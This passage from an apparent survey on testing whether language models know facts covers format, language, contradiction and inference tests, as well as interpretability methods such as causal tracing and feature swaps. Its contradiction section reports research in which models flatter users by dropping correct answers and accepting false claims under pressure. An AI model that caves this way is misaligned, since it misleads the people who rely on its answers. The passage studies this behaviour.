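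A further analysis addresses part of this problem. If facts differed only in how well the model had learned them, and formats only in difficulty, each result (the logarithm of the right answer's probability) would be roughly a score for the fact plus a score for the format. In the final model, with the completion format left out, 23 percent of the variation came from particular combinations of fact and format. Some of this could be a ceiling effect, since a fact that is already nearly certain in one format has no room to improve there. Differences between wordings accounted for another 39 percent.

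Elhelo and colleagues then looked for an explanation inside four other models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They searched for small sets of components, meaning attention heads and individual neurons, that one fact needed in one format. For the open question about France, a set had to meet three conditions:

- **Necessity.** Switching the components off makes the model fail the open question about France.
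- **Sufficiency.** The researchers replace "France" in the question with meaningless letters, then copy in the components' activations from the original question. The model answers "Paris" again.
- **Specificity.** Neither intervention has much effect on France in other formats, or on open questions about other countries.

They found such sets in all four models. In OLMo 2 7B, tested on countries' official languages, switching off a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29 to 89 percent, and on anything else by no more than 8 percent. Copying in the activations restored 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost by hiding the country's name. The sets for different formats shared few components, even when the search allowed overlap.

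These results are evidence against the idea that the models store facts in a single database. The researchers argue that the results also rule out one shared entry for each fact with a separate reading mechanism for each format. Damage to the shared entry for France's capital would affect that fact in every format, and damage to a reading mechanism would affect every country in that format. The damage they found affected only one fact in one format.

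But the search penalised any set whose removal did wider damage, so it would have passed over any entry the formats shared. The experiment shows that the models have components specific to a fact and a format, but not that the formats share nothing. The researchers acknowledge that a sufficient set need not contain the whole fact, and that they did not count how many different sets could support the same fact. They tested only facts that the models already handled well in every format, so the capital of France is a fair comparison.

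Reasoning before answering seems to let a model use what it has stored for other formats. In one test with Gemma 2 9B, switching off the set of components tied to the tested format lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered at once, and by 12 to 30 percent when it reasoned first. Switching off the most damaging set from another format lowered accuracy by at most 8 percent when the model answered at once, and by 11 to 31 percent when it reasoned first. An evaluator should therefore record whether the model reasoned, because a correct answer in one format may depend on components tied to another.

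### Changing the language

A translation shares even less wording with the original question than a paraphrase does. The right answer to "Qual è la capitale della Francia?" is "Parigi", so a model can't produce it by completing a memorised English sentence, although it may have memorised an Italian one. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended the ParaRel method to other languages and found considerably lower consistency outside English. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers are still unstable across languages in four newer models, including Llama 4 Maverick.

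Counting how often answers agree across languages can be misleading, because a model that always answers correctly also always answers consistently. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore compares consistency only among pairs of answers that are equally accurate. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of claims the model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in another language.

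A wrong answer in Yorùbá may mean that the model doesn't know the fact or that it is bad at Yorùbá. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by varying both the language and the country. Native speakers wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics, in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and translated them into English. The researchers asked eight models the questions in all five languages, about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table gives the average accuracy in English and in Yorùbá, which had the lowest scores.

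| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 49% | 20% |
| Yorùbá | 27% | 28% | 11% |

In English, the models scored about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the United States and the United Kingdom, so most of their errors about Nigeria probably came from missing facts. In Yorùbá, their accuracy on the United States and the United Kingdom fell by nearly half. This drop came from the language, since the models could give many more of the same facts in English.

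Afolabi and colleagues also kept the questions in the Nigerian languages and asked for answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than two points in each language. Answering in English removes only the difficulty of writing the answer, and the model may still have misread the question, so this result does not establish their conclusion that a model that fails in Yorùbá does not know the fact. *PolyFact* (2026) cites evidence that models can fail both at understanding the question and at writing the answer. Asking the whole question in English is a better check, because a right answer then means that the fact probably isn't missing from the model.

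The study tests fewer independent facts than it has questions, since 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one survey report. Its questions are also much harder than naming a capital. When the researchers tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries, it answered 98 percent of the politics questions correctly and 26 percent of the statistics questions. If such a model named the wrong capital for France in some language, the cause would more likely be the language than the model not knowing the capital.

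### Contradicting the answer

An evaluator can also keep the question the same and dispute the answer, as Schwitzgebel did by insisting on Nice. The scoring rule should be strict and fixed in advance. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts a claim as held only if the model asserts it at the start and again after each of two rebuttals. The scorer also has to judge the claim itself and ignore any apology or expression of agreement. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) includes a case in which a model told a doubtful user that they were right and apologised for its supposed error, but gave the same correct year for the fall of the Berlin Wall.

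Whether a model gives in depends partly on how strongly it preferred the right answer to begin with. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measure this preference as a margin. For Paris against Lyon, the margin is

*S*<sub>0</sub> = log *P*(Paris) − log *P*(Lyon)

Pressure from the user changes the margin, which is the natural log of Paris's probability divided by Lyon's, and the model switches to Lyon if the margin falls below zero. Suppose a user's insistence lowers the margin by 2 in each of two models. A model that gives Paris 98 percent and Lyon 0.1 percent starts with a margin of about 6.9 and keeps its answer. A model that gives them 60 and 30 percent starts with a margin of about 0.7 and switches.

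The researchers tested 56 open models on two-option questions for which the models preferred the right answer when the prompt favoured neither option. When the prompt said that an expert favoured the wrong option, the models switched to it 55 percent of the time. They switched 17 percent of the time when a user favoured it but was very unsure, and 47 percent when the user was very sure. Prompts that described the user but endorsed no answer had almost no effect. Two models that prefer the right answer by the same margin can still differ in how much a prompt shifts their preference, so switching does not by itself measure how firmly a model holds a fact.

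Sokol and colleagues applied more sustained pressure, with up to 20 different challenges in one conversation. One of their false claims was that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Some models released by October 2025, including versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, accepted it after the user argued that the two of them were friends and that friends trust each other. The newer models that resisted this argument gave in to later challenges, such as the argument that they couldn't really know anything. The criterion was strict, because suspending judgement counted as a failure, and one failure in five runs was enough for a model to fail. The researchers did not test people, some of whom might also give in to end such a conversation.

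A conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, so a model that is argued into a wrong answer has not lost the fact. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings and pressed it to accept a particular wrong answer. Once it did, they asked again under different conditions. In 46 such cases, Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer 16 times with the whole argument still in its prompt, and 42 times when a neutral exchange replaced it. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested were not statistically reliable.

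The wording of the contradiction also mattered. When the researchers replaced their standard contradiction with 12 others, the share of wrong answers the models accepted fell by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. An evaluator should therefore use several forms of contradiction.

Asking a model to recall what it knows before it answers does not reliably stop it from adopting a false answer from a supplied passage. *FutureBench* (2026) examined 31 cases in which o4-mini had dropped a right answer for a false one in the passage. When o4-mini was asked to state what it knew and compare that with the passage before answering, it still gave the false answer in 27 cases. For the capital of France, the evaluator can instead repeat the question in a new conversation. If the model says "Paris" again, it can still recall the fact, but the evaluator has also learned that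 the model won't always stick to that answer.

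## Testing what the model infers from the fact

Tests that vary the wording, format or language all require the same piece of information, so a model that has memorised enough sentences could pass every one of them. Questions about what follows from the fact are harder to answer from memory alone. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France can work out that Lyon is not, and that a meeting in the French capital will take place in Paris, without having heard either statement before.

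A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because an inference usually depends on other facts too. A model that can't name the capital of the country where the Pont du Gard stands may not know that this Roman aqueduct is in France. The evaluator should first ask about each fact separately, and use the combined question only if the model gets them all right.

### A graded set of questions

The questions in the table are ordered roughly from easy to hard. A model could answer each question about France correctly by using a shortcut, so the last column contains the same questions about Turkey, where the best-known city is Istanbul but the capital is Ankara.

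| Test | Question about France | Right answer | How a model could get it right without the fact | Comparison question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Is Lyon the capital of France? | No | By choosing the better-known city | Is Istanbul the capital of Turkey? (No) |
| Reversal | Which country has Paris as its capital? | France | By naming the country Paris is in | Which country has Istanbul as its capital? (None) |
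| Two-step | What is the capital of the country where the Pont du Gard stands? | Paris | By naming that country's best-known city | The same question about Hagia Sophia (Ankara) |
| Practical use | Plan a week in France that avoids the capital. | A plan without Paris | By avoiding the most popular city | The same request for Turkey (Istanbul is fine, Ankara is not) |

### Ruling out Lyon

If Paris is the capital of France and a country has only one capital, then Lyon is not the capital of France. Some countries are exceptions to the one-capital rule, such as South Africa, which has three, but France is not. Lyon is a good city to ask about because it was a Roman provincial capital and people call it the capital of gastronomy, so "Lyon" and "capital" appear together in text.

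Early models handled negation badly. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added "not" to the sentences of the LAMA test and checked whether a model's top prediction changed. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". Its top prediction stayed the same for 45 percent of facts in relations where many subjects share an object, and for 23 percent of one-to-one facts, which include capitals. Transformer-XL's top prediction stayed the same for 89 percent of the one-to-one facts.

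Kassner and Schütze thought the models handled capitals sensibly in one respect. After "The capital of X is not", the top predictions were words like "listed" and "known" instead of cities. Those predictions are natural English, but they show only that the models had learned which words tend to follow "is not", and don't show that the models would have rejected Lyon as the capital of France.

A further experiment suggests that the training task partly caused the failure. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on artificial statements such as "x is good" and "x is not bad", which imply each other. The model correctly completed 90 percent of the sentences it had seen, but only 20 percent of new ones. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled all the new ones correctly. Current assistants have had far more training in answering questions than BERT,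 so a plain yes-or-no question about Lyon should be easy for them.

A stricter test compares the model's credence in a statement with its credence in the denial. Hofweber and colleagues argue that for a rational believer the two should add up to 1:

*cr*(*p*) + *cr*(not *p*) = 1

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.02 that Lyon is the capital and 0.70 that Lyon is not the capital. It answers both questions correctly, but its credences add up to 0.72 instead of 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat adding up to 1 as a standard that a model can fail to meet, not as part of what credence means. They add that a model trained on contradictory text could have a credence above 0.5 in both statements.

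### Reversing the fact

Models can learn a fact in one direction only. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 on short statements about them, with 30 wordings of each fact. Some facts always appeared with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". For these, the model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when prompted with the name. For facts taught with the name first, the scores were 50.0 percent in the same direction and zero in reverse, where the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

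The models could easily reverse a statement in their prompt, so the difficulty was with stored facts, not the logic. The training objective is the likely cause. Training on "The capital of France is Paris" raises the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it does not reward a higher probability of "France" after "Paris is the capital of". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. That model stores the two directions in separate blocks of a matrix, and training on one direction leaves the other block at zero.

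Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 correctly answered 79 percent of questions asking for a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parents it had named and asked for their child, it succeeded for only 33 percent, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. Humans also find it harder to recall sequences backwards, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as stark as the gap with invented names.

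Newer models do much better. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each model, they looked at the facts it could reproduce when shown the passage leading up to them. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of these when the question followed the order of the passage, and 74 percent when the question reversed it. Letting GPT-5 reason first cut the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models.

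Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in one. The multiple-choice result is weaker support for this than it seems. A model that sees France, Spain, Italy and Poland as options could recall each country's capital and pick the one whose capital is Paris, which requires only the association from country to capital.

A right answer to an open reversed question doesn't prove that the model stores one fact for both directions either. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used training methods that also require a model to predict earlier words from later ones. On invented celebrities, these raised accuracy in the untaught direction from near zero to 45 percent for a Gemma model and 86.4 percent for BERT-large. Accuracy fell back to zero if the training never required the model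 to predict the name that came first. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a probe could not distinguish the step between these two representations from the step to some other fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues think the models had stored two separate entries, although their probe could detect only linear relationships.

Diffusion language models can fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. According to research cited in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), this weakens the reversal problem but doesn't remove it.

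Reversal is a weak test for the capital of France because people write "Paris is the capital of France" as readily as "The capital of France is Paris". A model could pass by memorising both sentences without connecting them. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that reversal failures persist even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few words to be very common and most to be rare. A fact about rare names may appear in only one order, however large the collection of text. Reversal would therefore be a better test of whether a model knows that Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau.

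The reversed question also needs careful wording. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two names in a statement does not always give a valid reversal. For example, "Paris is a city in France" doesn't imply that "Paris" is the only right answer to "Which city is in France?" The question about France should include the word "capital", and the question about Istanbul checks whether the model notices that word. A model that answers "Turkey" is probably just naming the country Istanbul is in.

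### Combining two facts

The question about the Pont du Gard doesn't mention France, so the model has to supply the country. If it can write out its reasoning, it can first state that the Pont du Gard is in France and then complete a familiar sentence about the French capital. This is a good way to use the fact, but the model only has to recall two facts separately. Researchers who want to know whether a model can connect stored facts internally make it answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning.

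*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research in which models often failed such questions even when they could answer both of the simpler ones. A right answer can also be misleading. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because the actress and the country often appear together. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text. Their rule would exclude the Eiffel Tower from a question about the French capital, and probably the Pont du Gard too, since travel pages mention it alongside Paris. Hagia Sophia and Ankara must also appear together on some pages, but Hagia Sophia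 is more obviously associated with Istanbul, which would be the wrong answer to a question about the Turkish capital.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, designed questions that are much harder to answer by association, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year found by adding the atomic number of technetium to 1900. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5 percent.

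| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers carry no information about the answer but give the model more room for computation. Without them, Opus 4 got 17 percent of the two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 46 percent. The Gemini scores are less certain because Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

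The familiarity of the facts may also matter. On a subset of better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 percent, though Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53. The capital of France is more familiar than almost any fact in these questions, and these models are no longer the newest, so a current assistant should probably answer the question about the Pont du Gard correctly.

A model that fails to make the inference may still have learned that Paris is the capital of France. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested inference with all the necessary facts in the prompt. Three sentences gave people's birth years, and three more each said that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group, so guessing among the three years would score 33.3 percent. Of the largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and were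 trained on a trillion tokens, only the standard transformers did clearly better than guessing, at about 50 percent. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Yet every model could report a directly stated birth year at least 99.1 percent of the time.

What a model can infer from a fact also depends on how it learned the fact. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Tests that use only invented facts may therefore underestimate what a model can infer from the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which appears in many contexts in its training data.

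### Recognising Paris from distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) taught GPT-3.5 about Paris without naming it. They gave code names to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, then trained the model to answer questions about each coded city's distance and direction from known cities, such as the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney. The known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers changed each distance by a random amount of up to 200 km so that the model couldn't match it to a memorised figure. The training set had about 5,000 examples for each coded city, none of which gave its real name or country.

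The researchers then asked for each city's real name, without letting the model reason in writing. It was right 56 percent of the time on average across the five cities. They also asked which of five foods people commonly eat there. The model gave the right food an average probability of 57 percent, even when the other four came from nearby countries, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. No training example connected City 50337 with boeuf bourguignon, so the model had to combine what it had inferred about the city with what it had already learned about France.

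A model might name Paris only because Paris is famous. To check for this, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the model gave each city's name when asked about the other codes, and its accuracy was well above that baseline. They also gave it multiple-choice questions in which the other options were Marseille, Toulouse, Lyon and Nice. But fame did affect the results. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even when the training included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers had chosen famous cities for the main experiment partly to avoid this problem.

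The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3.5 could use information about Paris in a task unlike any it had trained on, which a memorised sentence would not allow. It is less direct evidence that the model knew Paris is the capital, because the model could recognise Paris by its position and connect it with French food without using that fact. An evaluator could test for it by asking which country's government sits in City 50337.

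### Using the fact in a plan

Schwitzgebel's request for a trip that avoids the capital tests whether the fact affects a task that is mainly about something else. A model might name the capital correctly and still include it in the trip, just as it can explain a rhyme scheme and then fail to follow it.

A plan without Paris is evidence that the model used the fact only if the model would normally have included Paris. The evaluator can make the request 20 times with the condition "avoid the capital" and 20 times without it. If Paris appears in 19 of the plans made without the condition and in one of the plans made with it, the condition clearly made a difference. The model may still have taken "avoid the capital" to mean "avoid the busiest tourist city". In a plan for Turkey, that mistake would remove Istanbul and could leave in Ankara, the capital. The evaluator should also decide beforehand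 whether changing trains in Paris counts as a visit.

### Which inferences should count

Judging a model by its inferences could be too strict. Tb-knowledge requires *closure*, meaning belief in everything that follows from a fact, and people don't meet that standard either. For example, Paris is further north than Seattle, so the capital of France is too, but many people who can name the capital would probably get this wrong. It would be absurd to conclude they don't know the capital.

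Testing for closure isn't practical either. Hofweber and colleagues point out that even checking a large body of statements for consistency is a very hard computational problem. A basic version, deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Hofweber and colleagues also distinguish between breaking a rule of rationality and not being subject to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational but still has beliefs, while a toaster can't be irrational because it has no beliefs that could conflict. So missing one consequence of a fact may be a fault in a model that still holds the fact, as with the model that knew platypuses were mammals but said that mammals don't lay eggs.

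The best reply to the objection is to count only consequences that are relevant, as p-knowledge does, and easy to infer. If someone says that Paris is the capital of France but can't say whether Lyon is, we would doubt that they understood their own statement. We wouldn't doubt it if they got the comparison with Seattle wrong. But "easy" and "relevant" are vague, so an evaluator who has seen the answers could dismiss any failure as too hard or irrelevant. The evaluator should therefore list the consequences to test before seeing the answers.

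Calderon and colleagues provide a model for this. In their definition, a model knows a fact *f* if

*g*(*q*) > *τ* for every question *q* in *Q*<sub>*f*</sub>

Here *Q*<sub>*f*</sub> is a fixed set of questions about the fact, *g*(*q*) is the share of right answers to a question when the model answers it several times, and *τ* is the pass mark. They used two direct and two reversed questions for each fact, eight answers to each question and a pass mark of 0.5. An evaluator can extend the set to other inferences as follows:

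1. Write down consequences that follow from the French fact and at most one other fact.
2. Put them to a group of people who can name the capital, and keep those that nearly everyone gets right. This should remove the question about Seattle.
3. Remove any that don't matter for the intended use, such as "Either Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese".
4. Add a matching question about a country where the obvious shortcut fails.
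5. Record how often to ask each question, whether the model may reason first, and what counts as a pass.

The second step relies on people to decide what is easy, and what is easy for people may not be easy for a model. This is acceptable if the aim is to find out whether users can rely on the model as they would on a person who knows the capital. The model should then normally be allowed to reason in writing, since a person may also think before answering.

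The pass mark should allow for slips. If a model that holds the fact has an independent chance *s* of slipping on each of *n* questions, it gets them all right with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 20 questions and a slip rate of 2 percent, that probability is about 67 percent, so requiring a perfect score would fail about a third of such models. Requiring at least 18 right answers would pass about 99 percent of them.

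This allowance covers occasional slips, not a question the model gets wrong every time. If the model keeps recommending Paris to travellers who ask to avoid the capital, the evaluator should report that failure separately from the total score, even if every other answer is correct.

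## Looking for the fact in the model's internal states

A model could pass all the tests so far by using a separate mechanism for each question. Researchers who can run the model themselves can look for such mechanisms by recording its activations as it answers, or by altering those activations to see whether the answer changes. Altering them affects only that run, because the parameters stay the same.

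### How "France" leads to "Paris"

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the prompt, called the token's *state*, and each layer adds something to it:

*h*<sub>*l*</sub> = *h*<sub>*l*−1</sub> + *a*<sub>*l*</sub> + *m*<sub>*l*</sub>

Here *h*<sub>*l*</sub> is the state after layer *l*. The attention heads contribute *a*<sub>*l*</sub>, which brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network contributes *m*<sub>*l*</sub>, which it computes from this token's state alone. The model predicts the next word from the final state of the last token. In "The capital of France is", the last token is "is", so information about France has to reach that token's state before the model can answer "Paris".

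Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find out which states matter most along the way. It compares three runs of the same prompt:

1. **Clean run.** The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save every state.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the tokens that name the Space Needle, which usually makes the model answer wrongly.
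3. **Restored run.** They add the same noise but put back one of the saved states.

The effect of that state is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the right answer:

effect = *P*<sub>restored</sub>(Seattle) − *P*<sub>corrupted</sub>(Seattle)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the feed-forward networks' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect in the last layers, as expected so close to the output. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward networks in the middle layers store facts about a subject and add them to its state, and that attention later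 copies the result to the last token of the prompt.

Later work found the same two sites in other models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) also found a strong effect of early attention in GPT-J, probably because the model was combining the tokens of multi-token names. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both sites in four diffusion models, although these models do not generate text from left to right.

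Causal tracing identifies states that can restore the answer, but it doesn't show how the information travels. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this by blocking attention from the last token to earlier ones at chosen layers. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which carries the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45 percent at earlier layers.

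They also used the model's output layer to translate the subject's state into words. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Indonesia", "Jakarta" and "Palace", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". So the state seems to contain a loose collection of associations as well as facts. For the capital of France, their account has three steps:

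1. Early layers add things associated with France to the state of "France", Paris among them.
2. The information that the question is about a capital moves to the last token.
3. Attention heads in later layers use that information to extract "Paris" from the state of "France".

Geva and colleagues observed this kind of extraction in about 70 percent of predictions. The answer depends on both the country and the relation, as it would in recall, but some of these predictions may have come from shortcuts. Geva and colleagues selected questions only by whether the models answered them correctly. The 1,209 questions for GPT-2 XL were apparently the same CounterFact items that Saynova and colleagues later sorted, concluding that only 40 percent might be exact recall. A model that names a country's best-known city could also add "Paris" to the state of "France" and extract it later.

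*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that models recall a fact by adding up several contributions rather than through a single extraction step. Some attention heads respond to the relation, largely regardless of the subject. For a question about the capital of France, such heads would raise the probability of Berlin and Rome along with Paris, while other parts of the network favour words associated with France. "Paris" gets the highest total because both contributions raise it. Replacing the activations of the strongest relation heads did not lower accuracy on average, which suggests that their contribution doesn't depend on the subject. Preliminary results suggest that this independence is weaker in larger models.

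### Changing the state that Dallas is in

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, answers a two-step question. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The question has the same form as the one about the Pont du Gard. The model could answer it by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling that state's capital, or by associating Dallas directly with Austin.

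Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a replacement model with 30 million *features*, artificial units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They then drew a graph of how the features influenced each other. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to activate features for saying "Austin". The Dallas features also influenced the features for saying "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

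The replacement model only approximates Claude, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas could not have produced California's capital, so Claude must have been using a representation of the state to find the answer.

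The experiment does not show how much the shortcut normally contributes. It was also picked from the method's successes, and the researchers say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A later Anthropic paper tested swaps like this on a larger scale. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates what words a state in the middle of the network inclines the model to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they measured how small changes to a state affect the final states from which the model predicts words, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix *J*, and the lens scores every word in the vocabulary by

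softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*))

where *h* is the state, norm is a rescaling step, *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn a final state into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each word corresponds to a direction in the state, so the researchers can exchange the amounts of "France" and "China" and leave the rest as it was.

They made this swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on separate prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. They then tried 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers. The intended answer became the model's most likely one in 76 cases, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Country swaps worked most reliably.

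The France swap is good evidence that the model uses one internal representation of France to answer several questions. If it had only memorised a separate sentence for each question, swapping one representation should not have changed all three answers correctly. But the swap changes the country, not the association between France and Paris, so separate components for each question format, like those Elhelo and colleagues found, could all use the same representation of France.

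Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the unspoken intermediate step in 50 two-step questions. For a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal states changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded for 54 percent of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, and that the swaps did not succeed merely because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8".

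### Information the model doesn't use

The simplest way to look for information in a state is with a probe. A linear probe for truth computes

*w* · *h* + *b*

from the state *h* and labels the statement true if the result is above zero. Researchers find the weights *w* and the number *b* by training on statements they have already labelled. The probe never sees the statement itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to using a brain scan to tell whether a person believes a claim.

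A probe can be accurate because it detects something that merely correlates with truth, as the failures on negated sentences showed. The result also depends on how researchers label statements that are neither true nor false. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how far a probe's dividing line moves when those labels change. Even if a probe detects the right information, that does not show that the model uses it.

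An experiment with the Jacobian lens illustrates the difference. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude four kinds of task involving a Spanish passage: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage, and checking whether the passage switched languages. "Spanish" was among the lens's top words in all four. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's states. Claude now named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when a French sentence was inserted into the passage. The pattern held across eight passages.

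A researcher might read "Paris" from a model's internal state during a task that doesn't depend on that representation. It is also unclear how much answering a plain question about a capital depends on the representations that the lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the tasks that seem not to need them. Yet the France swap changed the capital that the model named, and suppressing these representations made Sonnet 4.5 much worse at trivia questions.

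Mendozza and Søgaard applied Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief to whole states and individual attention heads. They found both readable information and evidence that the model uses it, with particularly encouraging results for the heads. They think this supports ascribing beliefs to models on some functionalist accounts, which define a belief by the role it plays. But the results were only moderate for coherence, the criterion closest to the objection about "Paris".

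### Moving a wrong answer to the right one

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) put 2,256 factual questions to four open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and studied the models' internal states at the end of each prompt. The questions had 62 possible answers, all countries, cities, languages or sports. For each answer and layer, the *centroid* is the average state across all the questions to which the model gave that answer, rightly or wrongly. The centroid for Argentina, for example, averages states from questions about people, towns and films.

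In Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest centroid matched the model's answer for 32 percent of questions at layer 14 and 71 percent at layer 15, which is 47 percent of the way through the network. The other three models had a similar one-layer jump later, between 62 and 71 percent of the way through. After the jump, centroids made from one relation usually identified the same answer in another. In Llama-3.1-8B, they did so 91 percent of the time at 90 percent of the way through the network.

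To test whether the models use these regions, Rana took between 121 and 233 wrongly answered questions per model and changed the state at one layer to

*h*′ = *h* + (*c*<sub>right</sub> − *c*<sub>given</sub>)

where *c*<sub>given</sub> is the centroid of the wrong answer and *c*<sub>right</sub> that of the right one. At 90 percent of the network's depth, this corrected 83 to 97 percent of the answers, depending on the model. Moving the state by the same distance in a random direction corrected 2 to 4 percent. Before the jump, moves towards the right centroid corrected at most 1 percent.

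The late moves were very large, at 42 to 49 percent of the length of the state. Rana acknowledges that moves so close to the output could simply write the new answer into the state. Better evidence comes from small moves of similar size, which corrected 0 to 1 percent of answers before the jump and 4 to 16 percent after it. This suggests that the jump matters to the model's answers, but the effect is far smaller than the headline figures. Rana's tests also can't distinguish a centroid from a plan to say a particular word.

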